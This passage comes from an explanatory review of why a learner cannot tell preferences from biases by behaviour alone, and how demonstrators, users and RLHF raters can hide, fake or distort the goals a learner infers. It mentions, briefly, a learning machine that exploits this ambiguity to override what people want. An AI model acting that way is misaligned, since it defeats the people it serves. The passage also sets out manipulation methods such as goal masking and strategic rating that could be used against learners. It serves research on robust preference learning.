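When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Most of the explanations in the table look contrived, so it seems this rule should eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object.

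Applying the human model to the reward function takes one short instruction and produces the behaviour, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than the behaviour itself. The degenerate pairs consist of the behaviour plus a few short instructions, so they are about as short as a pair can be. If the shortest pair took a million bits and the extra instructions took 200, each degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,200 bits. Reversing a pair also takes a short instruction, so the reversed pair is about as long as the original.

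The proof depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language that writes the friend's explanation as "0" and needs millions of symbols for every other explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a language in which the operations they use, such as flipping both signs or turning a behaviour into a matching reward function, take little code. Ordinary languages seem to meet this requirement, but researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. To pick a language because it makes the right explanation short, a designer must first decide which explanation is right.

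Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the designer also counts running time, the indifferent pair still scores well, because it takes about as long to run as the behaviour alone. If only the reward function has to be simple, the indifferent pair scores best because its rewards are all zero. If only the human model has to be simple, the greedy pair scores well.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the reasonable explanation is more complicated than the degenerate ones. The lack of proof matters because, if the friend's explanation were the shortest, a machine that preferred simpler explanations could find it. Under the usual form of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation 20 bits shorter than a rival would be about a million times as probable.

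One argument for the conjecture is that an accurate account of human error has to be very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account has to include the strength of this bias for every product and person. This argument isn't decisive, because a table of everything a person would do is also very detailed, and the account of error might add little to it.

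Disagreement about what counts as an error is better evidence that behaviour cannot show which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other answer. If observers who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it are mistakes, identifying the mistakes probably requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more generally that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than a full description of what the person would do.

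This argument is still not a proof. In the peer reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer objected that an earlier version of the argument relied on a strong and unjustified assumption about complexity. After reading the reply, the reviewer accepted that the assumption was plausible.

The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. The instructions "take the better option" and "take the worse option" are about the same length. Even if one of the two pairs is slightly shorter, there is no reason to expect it to be the right one.

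The same argument doesn't make Occam's razor useless in physics, because a physicist can use either of two theories that make the same predictions without going wrong. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell that theory from relativity. But a machine choosing between two goals that predict the same behaviour can go wrong, because it acts on the goal it chooses. It hides the cigarettes if it maximises the friend's reward function, and hands them out if it maximises the reversed function.

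### How badly a machine could do

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to put a number on the danger. Regret here is the shortfall from the best the machine could have done. For any course of action it might choose:

largest regret under any reward function ≥ ½ × largest regret possible

Suppose a machine must hand over or withhold a cigarette, and each outcome is worth between −1 and 1 to the person. The largest possible regret is 2, when the machine chooses an outcome worth −1 and the other was worth 1. Always handing over the cigarette risks a regret of 2, and so does always withholding it. If the machine tosses a coin, its average regret is never more than 1, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

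This result is for the worst case over every conceivable goal, so it doesn't show that real learners do this badly. It no longer applies once the designer has grounds to rule some goals out. The same reviewer thought the result added little to Everitt's and the argument about simplicity was the main contribution. That seems right, since nobody expects a learner to do well with no assumptions.

### Alice's poker hand

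A poker example shows what information from inside a person's head could add to evidence from their behaviour. Alice holds the kings of clubs and hearts, and the shared cards are 7♥ 10♣ 10♠ Q♣ K♦, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. If his cards are random, the chance is 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, and the player with the better hand will win the money, or she can fold and let Bob have it.

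She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and went by the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have taken his confidence to mean that he had the tens. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could answer the question. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two versions. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who reads the code can see which Alice wants the money, provided that the number labelled as her chance of winning really does estimate it. A human brain has no such labels, so someone would first have to work out what its signals mean.

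Watching more hands would also separate these two programs. If Bob looked worried, the Alice who wants money would still call with these cards, and the other Alice would fold. But by the first theorem, other pairs, including a reversed version of the right explanation, would still fit all the hands.

### What people add to the evidence

People are good at working out what others want. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can do this even when the other person fails. Stuart Russell has questioned the theorem's practical importance on similar grounds. According to *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, his example was a game that Garry Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be ridiculous to conclude that Kasparov was trying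 to lose and won by mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people make such judgements, and that the judgements often match. They conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. In Kasparov's case, people assume that a champion in a high-stakes match wants to win. If he had lost to a child learning the game, most people would guess that he lost on purpose.

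Russell's example shows that a few obvious assumptions rule out the most absurd goals, which is reassuring in practice, but they don't help with cases where people disagree, such as whether the evening cigarette is a mistake or a pleasure. The standard models of human behaviour are also normative assumptions, and they can be demanding. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a person could follow the Boltzmann formula perfectly only if they knew the exact value of every option.

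### Where a machine could get the assumptions

One source is tasks with known rewards, which Shah and colleagues also used. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues accept the theorem and train a neural network on such tasks to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit model of the human. They prove that with enough data this method approaches the best possible inference, as long as the people it is later applied to behave like those in the training data.

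They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. The demonstrators only gestured towards the target and never touched the object. The robot that learned from them closed 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward function, and methods based on imitation made no progress. In simpler reaching tasks, some demonstrators consistently aimed at the wrong place, and in the extreme case they aimed at the mirror image of the target. The network could correct even for this, because it could use the known rewards to learn how the error worked.

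The known rewards are the normative assumptions here. They came from a simulator whose reward function the researchers could read, but nobody can read a human's reward function. The gesture experiment used 1,280 practice tasks, each with 10,000 situations marked with the correct reward. In a version with misleading circular movements, the result fell from 78% to 2% when the data was cut to 80 tasks with 100 marked situations each. The guarantee also fails if a demonstrator behaves honestly during training and starts to deceive afterwards.

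Written language is a much larger source, since people have written a great deal about what they want and where they go wrong. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) asks whether a few labelled examples of biases and preferences might be enough for a machine to use this text. He worries that text is also behaviour. A machine could predict every word of a psychology paper and still treat the paper as something its author did, with no bearing on what anyone wants. He adds that greater intelligence wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty is in what "bias" and "preference" mean.

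Language models make the hopeful case more plausible than it was in 2020. A current model can easily handle the example of Kasparov's game, and can usually predict what people would call a mistake. The theorem allows such predictions, because what people call a mistake is observable. A designer makes the normative assumption by deciding that what people call mistakes really are mistakes. That assumption is sensible for many purposes, but people have often called harmless tastes vices, and a machine that relied on their judgment would treat those tastes as errors.

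A learner could also use people's stated judgements as evidence alongside their behaviour. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. A smoker may approve of quitting but keep smoking. If the same preference underlies both the approval and the behaviour, the difference between them must come from bias. Martin expects a learner would still need some labelled examples, but perhaps fewer. The learner also has to determine which source is more reliable. Someone may praise opera because their friends do but listen to pop because they love it, in which case their behaviour is the better guide.

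Brain data is the one source the theorem doesn't cover, because the theorem is only about behaviour. A scan could in principle show that a smoker weighs the options before lighting up, which would count against the indifferent pair. But it might also show a craving and a wish to quit at the same time. Somebody would then have to decide which is the person's goal, so brain data would make the normative assumption easier to state but wouldn't replace it.

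Assuming that people never make mistakes doesn't settle everything either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI that always does what it believes is best and whose reward the observer can see. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work, and the observer wants to know which it would choose for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. On a scale from −1 to 1, the advantage that the AI sees in one treatment could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't tell which it would pick. The observer is still uncertain about the AI's beliefs, even though its goal is known and it is assumed to make no mistakes in pursuing it.

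A more radical reply is that people have no reward function to find. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains behaviour as the completion of patterns learned from society, and treats rational choice as one more learned norm. It argues that Occam's razor favours this account, because one mechanism is simpler than a mechanism plus a utility function for every context. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also disputes that a reward function can represent what people value, partly because some values can't be measured on a common scale.

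These theories may well describe people better, but like the indifferent pair, they explain what someone does without assigning them a goal. A machine built to help that person still needs a standard for what would help. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes attributing preferences to someone in order to satisfy them from predicting what they will do. A theory can predict someone's behaviour well without showing how to help them.

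### Changing the goal without touching the record

If the inferred goal depends on assumptions about error, a deceiver can change the goal by changing those assumptions. Take a genuine record in which a person picks tea 73 times out of 100. With β at 1, the learner infers that tea is worth 1 more to them than coffee. Now suppose that a coffee company persuades the designer that people choose tea largely out of habit, and the designer adds a habit term of 2 to the formula:

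P(tea) = exp(r(tea) + 2) / (exp(r(tea) + 2) + exp(r(coffee)))

To fit the same record, coffee now has to be worth 1 more than tea. The learner infers that the person prefers coffee and that they keep picking tea by mistake. The company hasn't added any false choices to the record. The new model still predicts that the person will pick tea 73% of the time, so a designer who tests the two models on this person's future choices will find them equally accurate.

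A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows how much such a change can matter. A machine might infer that someone drinks coffee only because of a limitation, such as being unable to wake up without it, and help them cut down. It could equally infer that people avoid heroin by mistake, since those who try it then act as if they want it. Both inferences can fit the behaviour, but most people would accept only the first.

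The designer can set these assumptions, but so can whoever supplies the examples with known rewards or writes the text from which a language model learns what counts as a mistake. In RLHF, the person who instructs the raters may also set them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested in human studies whether designers can get people to express preferences in ways that fit the learner's model. Doing so could make the inferred reward more accurate, but it also means that the instructions deserve as much scrutiny as the answers.

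Because behaviour does not show which choices are mistakes, a deceiver can discredit honest evidence, for instance by convincing the designer that a person was manipulated and that their choices therefore reveal little about their goals. The learning machine can exploit this too. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe machines that override what people want.

An auditor who suspects a forged log can ask the person what they drank. To check the habit term, the auditor would have to ask whether the person would choose coffee after thinking about it, then decide whether that answer is a better guide to what they want than the 73 cups of tea.

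## Demonstrators who hide or fake their own goals

Most models of human behaviour assume that people choose as they would if nobody were watching. A demonstrator who knows that a learner is inferring their goal from their choices can break this assumption. They can hide their goal by acting in ways that fit several goals, or fake one by acting in ways that fit a false goal. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calls hiding "dissimulation", a term taken from the military strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley.

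In the tea example, a coffee lover can hide their preference by picking tea and coffee equally often, or fake a preference for tea by picking it every time. After ten choices, the learner still estimates a 50% chance that the hider likes tea, but it estimates odds of 22,000 to 1 in favour of the faker liking tea.

Someone who only means to hide a preference can end up faking indifference. Suppose the learner also considers that a person may like both drinks equally. A record of 50 teas and 50 coffees then favours indifference over a preference for coffee by about 165,000 to 1, so the learner becomes almost certain, wrongly, that the person has no preference.

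### Hiding a destination

Liu and colleagues give the example of an escort driver in Paris who could be heading for any of three destinations. The driver starts on a road that makes some progress towards all three but isn't the best route to any of them. A later right turn probably rules out one destination, but the route still suits the other two.

To plan such a route, the driver needs to know how good every move would be for someone heading to each destination. Ordinary reinforcement learning can supply these values in advance. The driver then predicts what an observer will conclude:

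P(destination | route) ∝ exp(−waste) × P(destination)

The waste for a destination is how much worse the driver's moves have been than the best moves towards it, added up over the route so far. Suppose three destinations start out equally likely. If the driver heads straight for the real one, wasting no points for it and 3 points for each of the others, the observer gives it a probability of 91%. If the driver instead takes a road that wastes 1 point for every destination, each stays at 33%.

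Liu and colleagues built two methods on this idea. Their ambiguity method considers only moves that make progress towards the real goal, and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It drops a false goal once it stops being plausible, because otherwise the agent zigzags between destinations. Their irrationality method scores each move by combining its value for the real goal with how senseless the route looks for every possible goal. The designer chooses how much weight to put on looking senseless.

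The researchers tested both methods on maps and in the video game Pac-Man, with a program as the observer. At each step, they took the probability the program gave to the likeliest false goal and subtracted the probability it gave to the real one. This difference averaged −0.24 for an honest agent and −0.16 for the ambiguity method. The irrationality method averaged −0.13 at a mild setting and −0.01 at a strong one, where the real goal and the likeliest false one were about equally probable to the program. But the strong setting sometimes made the route more than four times as long.

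The program did not account for deception, so Liu and colleagues also tested 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. The participants saw part of a route and estimated how likely each destination was. After a quarter of the route, they did little better than chance, even when the agent was honest. After three quarters, with three possible destinations, their estimates were about as accurate for an agent using the ambiguity method as for the honest agent. The deception worked better with five destinations because there were more false destinations to suggest. Participants had little reason to try hard, so a motivated observer might do better.

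### The price of masking a goal

A demonstrator who makes many choices can hide a goal by making each choice slightly worse. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) studies how a demonstrator can choose actions so that an observer using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) gets a poor estimate of the goal, while losing as little performance as possible.

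Their observer uses a test from economics. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost less, they presumably prefer the one they bought. If they buy the other basket on a day when the first would have cost less, the two purchases contradict each other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that this kind of test shows whether any utility function, the economists' term for a reward function, fits the recorded choices. If one does, the test gives a set of possible functions, not just one.

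Suppose a shopper has $6 a day for tea and coffee, and their enjoyment is the square root of the number of teas plus the square root of the number of coffees. On Monday tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped. The margin in the table is how much the other day's basket would have exceeded the shopper's budget. A positive margin means the shopper could not have bought that basket, so the two purchases can't contradict each other.

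| Monday | Tuesday | Margin | Enjoyment per day | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 teas, 1 coffee | 1 tea, 4 coffees | $3.00 | 3.00 | None |
| 3 teas, 1.5 coffees | 1.5 teas, 3 coffees | $1.50 | 2.96 | 1.4% |
| 2 teas, 2 coffees | 2 teas, 2 coffees | $0 | 2.83 | 5.7% |
| 3 coffees | 3 teas | −$3.00 | 1.73 | 42% |

The shopper in the top row buys what they enjoy most. Halving the margin reduces their enjoyment only slightly, because choices close to the best one are nearly as good. Buying two of each drink every day also fits someone who always wants equal amounts of both, whatever the prices. No utility function fits the purchases in the bottom row, but the shopper has lost much of their enjoyment.

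Pattanayak and colleagues apply the principle to radar. An enemy target sends signals to a radar and tries to infer from the responses how the radar makes decisions. The radar's designer chooses how much to shrink the margin by which the truth passes the target's test, then finds the smallest change in the responses that achieves this. The target knows the radar's utility function and tries to learn its budget, so the radar hides the budget by overspending. In a simulation with 100 rounds, shrinking the margin further required more overspending.

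*How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) masks a radar's utility function by having the radar choose worse responses, which lowers its performance. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022) extends masking to observers who use other inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms. Pattanayak and colleagues leave open what happens when the observer knows that the radar is masking.

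### Bluffing and scepticism

An observer who expects deception can adjust for it, and a demonstrator can plan for that adjustment. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a simulated game between a buyer and a seller. The seller watches the buyer walk to either an apple or an orange and eat it, then sets prices for both fruits, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. Each step of the walk reduces the buyer's payoff by 1.

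Suppose the orange is worth 9 to the buyer and the apple is worth 1. The orange is 8 steps away, the apple is 2 steps away, and nobody makes random errors. The seller starts with no idea which fruit the buyer likes.

| Buyer | Seller | First fruit | Price of the orange | Buyer's total gain | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the seller | Takes the choice at face value | Orange | 8.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
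| Predicts the seller | Takes the choice at face value | Apple | 4.50 | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| Predicts the seller | Expects a bluff | Apple | 4.94 | 3.06 | 4.94 |

A buyer who ignores the seller walks to the orange. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under that. A buyer who predicts this takes the apple instead. This buyer loses 2 on the first fruit but saves 3.50 on the price of the orange.

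A sceptical seller knows that almost any buyer who was thinking ahead would take the nearby apple. The seller therefore learns almost nothing from the choice and does best to charge about the same for both fruits. This recovers only a little of the lost income, because the seller still lacks the information that the bluff hid.

In the simulations, which include random error, the buyer who predicts the seller always takes an apple that is very close, whether or not they like apples. The sceptical seller ignores that choice but takes notice when a buyer walks a long way for an apple, because a bluff would have taken a lot of effort.

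Alon and colleagues add a buyer who predicts the sceptical seller but gains little from the extra reasoning. If the buyer walked to the orange, the seller would infer an extreme preference for it and charge even more. The buyer therefore has to keep bluffing, and can add only small tricks when the fruits are about equally far away. The computation required also grows exponentially with each level of reasoning.

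These buyers bluff, without being programmed to, because they can predict what the seller will infer and the seller would use their true preferences to charge them more. If a learner used those preferences to help them instead, the same ability to predict its inferences would give them a reason to teach it.

### Teaching a recommender

Many people already try to teach the systems that recommend music and videos. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with 657 people and a music player they had built. The player chose songs at random regardless of what listeners did, so differences between groups could not come from the recommendations.

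Participants who were told that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that it would give more weight to listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations afterwards rated 3.6 more songs than those who thought the study was about general tastes. They also made more use of controls that the instructions didn't mention, which suggests that they weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

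When Cen and colleagues asked about other platforms, about 47% of participants described changing their behaviour to influence recommendations. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied a lot between runs. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports that nearly 60% of surveyed TikTok users deliberately shaped their feeds. A majority also did so in the survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), where 32 people had also tried to influence other people's feeds, as can happen when several people share a learner.

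A person may choose what they enjoy now (plain doing) or what will lead the learner to the right conclusion (teaching). One participant in the music experiment hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they love the band and wanted more punk. The learner correctly infers that they want more music of that kind if it treats the thumbs-up as teaching, but wrongly infers that they like the song if it treats it as plain doing.

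But treating every like as teaching would also cause mistakes. Another participant avoids liking some songs because they may enjoy only one song by an artist and don't want a feed full of similar ones. If someone with the same taste clicks like without thinking about their feed, a learner that assumes teaching will recommend the artist's other work. Other users try to confuse the system. One clicks like on videos they dislike and leaves them playing in an empty room so that YouTube can't work out exactly what they want.

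These habits can mislead a company that compares two algorithms. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) point out that people may click "like" more often under a new algorithm because its suggestions are worse and they are trying to correct it. Their general point is that how people react depends on the algorithm as well as on what it shows them.

Haupt and colleagues show how users who honestly try to teach a platform what they like can give it a false picture of their whole group. In their model, a platform shows users a mixture of content, then bases its recommendations on what they choose to watch. Suppose users in a minority enjoy 90% of mainstream videos, 90% of videos aimed at their group and none of those aimed at the majority. They gain 1 from watching a video they like and lose 1 from watching one they dislike. If they care twice as much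 about later recommendations as about the videos they see now, their best strategy is to watch everything aimed at their group and nothing mainstream.

For every three videos on offer, one of each kind, a minority user who teaches this way gets an average enjoyment of 0.8 instead of 1.8. The platform wrongly infers that the group dislikes mainstream videos and loves everything made for it. Haupt and colleagues prove that, in a model with two groups, each member would do at least as well if the others in their group watched only what they liked. A platform that correctly allows for this behaviour serves users at least as well as one that treats their choices as their true tastes. But this requires knowing how common each set of tastes is, and most of the platform's data comes from people who may be choosing videos to shape their feeds.

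They suggest relying more on likes and "not interested" buttons, since people can press these without giving up a video they enjoy. They think a platform can use this feedback without accounting for strategic behaviour. The Blink-182 example is evidence against this, because people can also press the buttons strategically without giving anything up. The proposed automatic incognito mode seems more promising, because if the platform promises not to learn from mainstream videos, minority users have no reason to avoid them.

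People who are easily tempted have a harder time teaching a platform what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to start watching but impulsively how long to continue. If a tempting video keeps someone watching for 20 minutes and a useful one for 5, a platform that maximises viewing time will favour the useful video only if the person refuses the tempting one more than three quarters of the time. The person gives up some enjoyment with each refusal, so refusing is worthwhile only for someone who plans far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to plan.

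### Suspicion and its costs

A learner can guard against faking by treating it as one possible explanation for the choices it observes. Suppose the learner in the tea example gives a 10% chance that the demonstrator is faking and will pick tea every time, whatever they like. Five teas then raise its estimate that the demonstrator likes tea to 74%, instead of 99.3%. After ten teas the estimate falls to 58%, because an honest tea lover would probably have picked coffee at least once.

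The learner assumes that a faker would never pick coffee, so a faker who knows this can choose tea six times and coffee once. The learner then rules out faking and raises its estimate of the probability that the person likes tea to 99.3%. For an honest tea lover who happens to choose tea five times in a row, the estimate stays at 74%.

Hiding can leave a different trace, which is a route that is inefficient for every destination on the observer's list. The observer's formula in the Paris example doesn't detect this because it only compares the waste for one destination with the waste for another. A route that wastes 20 points for every destination therefore looks the same as one that wastes 1. An observer who also checked the total waste would notice the difference, but a driver who was lost or honestly heading somewhere not on the list would raise the same suspicion.

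Deceivers may also reveal themselves when they get what they wanted. The bluffing buyer takes the apple before the seller sets prices, then pays for the orange. By then the seller has lost money on that sale, but a learner that keeps watching could correct its estimate before the next one.

A designer can also test directly for shaping by changing what people believe about the learner while keeping their options the same, as Cen and colleagues did. If people's behaviour changes, they are probably choosing with the learner in mind. The designer can't use this test to tell a deceiver from a teacher, since both respond to how they think the learner works.

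Suspicion can leave both sides worse off when the demonstrator is honest. Suppose the sceptical seller meets the buyer who ignores sellers and walks to the orange. The seller assumes this buyer is thinking ahead and would walk there only if the orange were worth more than 9.75 to them, so the seller charges just under that. But the orange is worth only 9 to this buyer, who buys the apple for about 0.25 instead. The seller's income falls from 8 to 0.25, and the buyer's total gain falls from 2 to 1.75.

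People make similar mistakes. Liu and colleagues warned some participants about deception. Early in the honest agent's routes, those participants thought, on average, that a false destination was more likely than the real one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the participants suspected the agent of faking.

A sceptic who wrongly suspects deception may never discover the mistake. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) simulated a 12-round game in which a sender offers a receiver part of a sum of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything that round. A simple sender offers more after a rejection and less after an acceptance. A cunning sender pretends to make random offers, so that the receiver thinks rejecting them is pointless.

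A sceptical receiver recognises the cunning sender's deception and gets a better deal than a trusting receiver does. But it needs five rounds on average to recognise a sender whose offers really are random, while a less suspicious receiver needs two. It does even worse against the simple sender, whose low opening offers don't fit the trick the receiver expects. The receiver decides that these offers are random and accepts them, so it never learns that rejecting one would have brought a better offer.

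## False feedback in data collected from many people

Even when a learner is designed to help people, they can have a reason to bluff, as the fruit buyer did. If it serves several people who disagree, each may gain by exaggerating what they want. Some contributors may also want to damage the system or plant a false claim in it. Designers need different defences against the two groups, because self-interested people stop lying when it no longer benefits them, but saboteurs don't.

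### When several people share a robot

Fickinger and colleagues study a multi-principal assistance game, in which a robot watches several people, then acts to maximise some combination of their rewards, such as the total. Each person cares about only one part of the robot's goal, unlike in an ordinary assistance game.

Suppose a robot will serve a household of five whichever drink the most people picked while it was watching. Two people like tea best and two like coffee best. The fifth likes water best, then coffee, then tea. If the fifth person honestly picks water, tea and coffee tie and the robot tosses a coin. If they pick coffee, coffee wins. Their best choice depends on what the others pick, because if two of the others had picked water and two had picked tea, the fifth person would have done best by picking water.

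Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that an incentive to behave tactically is almost unavoidable in group decisions, and Fickinger and colleagues apply his theorem to robots that learn from demonstrations. They assume that people care much less about the demonstration than about what the robot does afterwards, and that the robot doesn't choose at random. Under these assumptions, only two kinds of rule give each person a best demonstration that doesn't depend on what the others do. One kind limits the robot to two possible outcomes, so nobody has a third option to be tactical about, and the other lets a single person decide.

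Gibbard's second theorem, from 1978, covers robots that choose partly at random. It shows that the only rules under which no one can gain by lying are mixtures of rules with two possible outcomes and rules that let one person choose from a set of options. For example, the robot could draw a name from a hat and serve that person's favourite drink.

In a small simulation, a person could sometimes get a better result by giving a robot a dishonest demonstration. Two people each demonstrated one 40-step route on a grid of 5 by 6 squares with three kinds of feature. The robot pooled the two routes, used a standard IRL method to infer a single reward function, and followed the best route for it. The second person valued the three features at 0.9, 1 and 0. This person did best by demonstrating honestly when the first person cared only about the first feature, but when the first person cared only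 about the third, a program that searched for the second person's best reply found a dishonest route.

The program looked for routes that overshoot. The robot's inference depends on the average of the two routes, so the second person can offset the first person's route. If the second person wants the robot to spend 20 steps on a certain kind of square and the first person's route includes none there, the second person's route should include all 40. The program's answers are approximate and Fickinger and colleagues report only two pairings, so the test doesn't show how often lying helps, but it does show that a person with the same tastes can have a reason to be honest in one group and dishonest in another.

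People have less reason to lie when they experience the consequences of the choices they demonstrate. Suppose each member of a household chooses their own drink every day for a trial period, and the robot then serves everyone the same drink once. One member values tea at 0.6, coffee at 0.4 and water at 0. They lose at least 0.2 on each day they fake a preference, and can gain at most 0.6 from the robot's drink, so they can never gain by lying on more than three days. In a 30-day trial, they will be honest at least 90% of the time. If the robot counts only each person's most frequent choice, a seven-day trial is enough to remove this person's incentive to lie, because they would have to lie on at least four days to change their most frequent choice.

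Fickinger and colleagues prove that longer trials raise the guaranteed share of honest choices. If the trial is no longer than the period in which the robot serves people, they can still gain from some lies, though from fewer than in an ordinary vote. In their model with three people and three options, people have a reason to lie in a vote but not in a demonstration for one ninth of possible preferences.

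Honest demonstrations can still lead to a poor result for the group. Suppose two people value tea at 0.51 and coffee at 0.49, while a third values only coffee, at 1. If everyone chooses their favourite, tea wins by two to one, even though coffee is worth a total of 1.98 to the group and tea only 1.02. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't made it before, which encourages people to reveal the rest of their ranking.

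### What one strategic rater can do

In RLHF, a rater loses nothing by lying about which of two answers is better. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites earlier research which found that RLHF implicitly uses a Borda count when it pools comparisons from raters who differ in ways the learner can't see. In a Borda count, an answer gets a point from each rater for every rival they rank below it. A rater can therefore use an old voting trick and help their favourite answer by ranking its strongest rivals lower than they really would.

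Suppose two raters rank A above B above C, and a third ranks B above C above A. A and B tie with four points each. If one of A's supporters claims that C is better than B, B loses a point and A wins.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what happens without this protection and what a designer gives up to get it. In their model, answers have features, each rater's reward function gives every feature a weight, and the designer wants to maximise the raters' average reward.

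Their proofs include an example with two raters, retold here as a choice between two styles of chatbot answer. Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on both, while style B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. But if Ana claims to dislike warmth as much as Ben likes it, their preferences on warmth cancel out and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Ana's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

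For one published method of combining raters, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can reduce the average reward from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. The rater does this by exaggerating the importance of a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose only the rater's favourite answer uses bullet points. If the rater claims to care enormously about bullet points, that answer wins, even if everyone else hates its content.

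Full strategyproofness also severely limits the choice of method. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat RLHF as an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the voting version of Gibbard's result. They conclude that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed answers.

Suppose a method always follows the first of five raters, who values answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.99, while the other four value X at 0 and Y at 1. The method picks X, for an average reward of 0.2, when Y would have given 0.998. In general, with k raters, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible result, however much data it has. Real raters probably agree more than these five do, but under the theorem a designer who wants a better guarantee has to make further assumptions.

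### Using a median instead of an average

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose the pessimistic median method, under which a rater can gain only a little by lying. The method estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, then takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature instead of the average. Because the estimates are uncertain, many medians are possible, and the method picks the behaviour with the best worst-case result across them.

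Suppose five raters honestly give a feature the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.34. If the last rater reports 5 instead of 0.5, the average rises to 1.24. If they want the system to use their own weight of 0.5, they can report 1.3, which makes the average 0.5. The median is 0.3 whatever the last rater reports.

The method needs more assumptions when there are several features and the estimates are uncertain. The raters' rewards must be weighted sums of features that the designer knows. The system must also be able to adjust each feature independently. Otherwise a rater might misreport one weight to influence another feature. For example, if detailed answers are always longer, someone who wants short answers might get them by pretending to dislike detail.

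Finally, each rater's comparisons must provide information about every way the system might behave. Ordinary guarantees for RLHF require this only for the best behaviour, but a rater who lies could push the system towards any other behaviour.

Under these conditions, the limit on what a rater can gain by lying halves when each rater provides four times as many comparisons. Leaving out some slowly changing terms, the loss compared with the best possible result is at most

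a × √(features / raters) + b × raters × √(features / comparisons per rater)

The numbers a and b don't depend on the number of raters. Adding raters shrinks the first term, which covers the difference between the median and the average, but increases the second, which covers errors in the estimated weights. If the designer doubles the number of raters, each rater must provide four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a company that collects a few ratings from each of a million users.

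A median also does not reflect how strongly a minority feels. If three of five honest raters give a feature a weight of 0 and the other two give it 1, the average is 0.4 but the median is 0.

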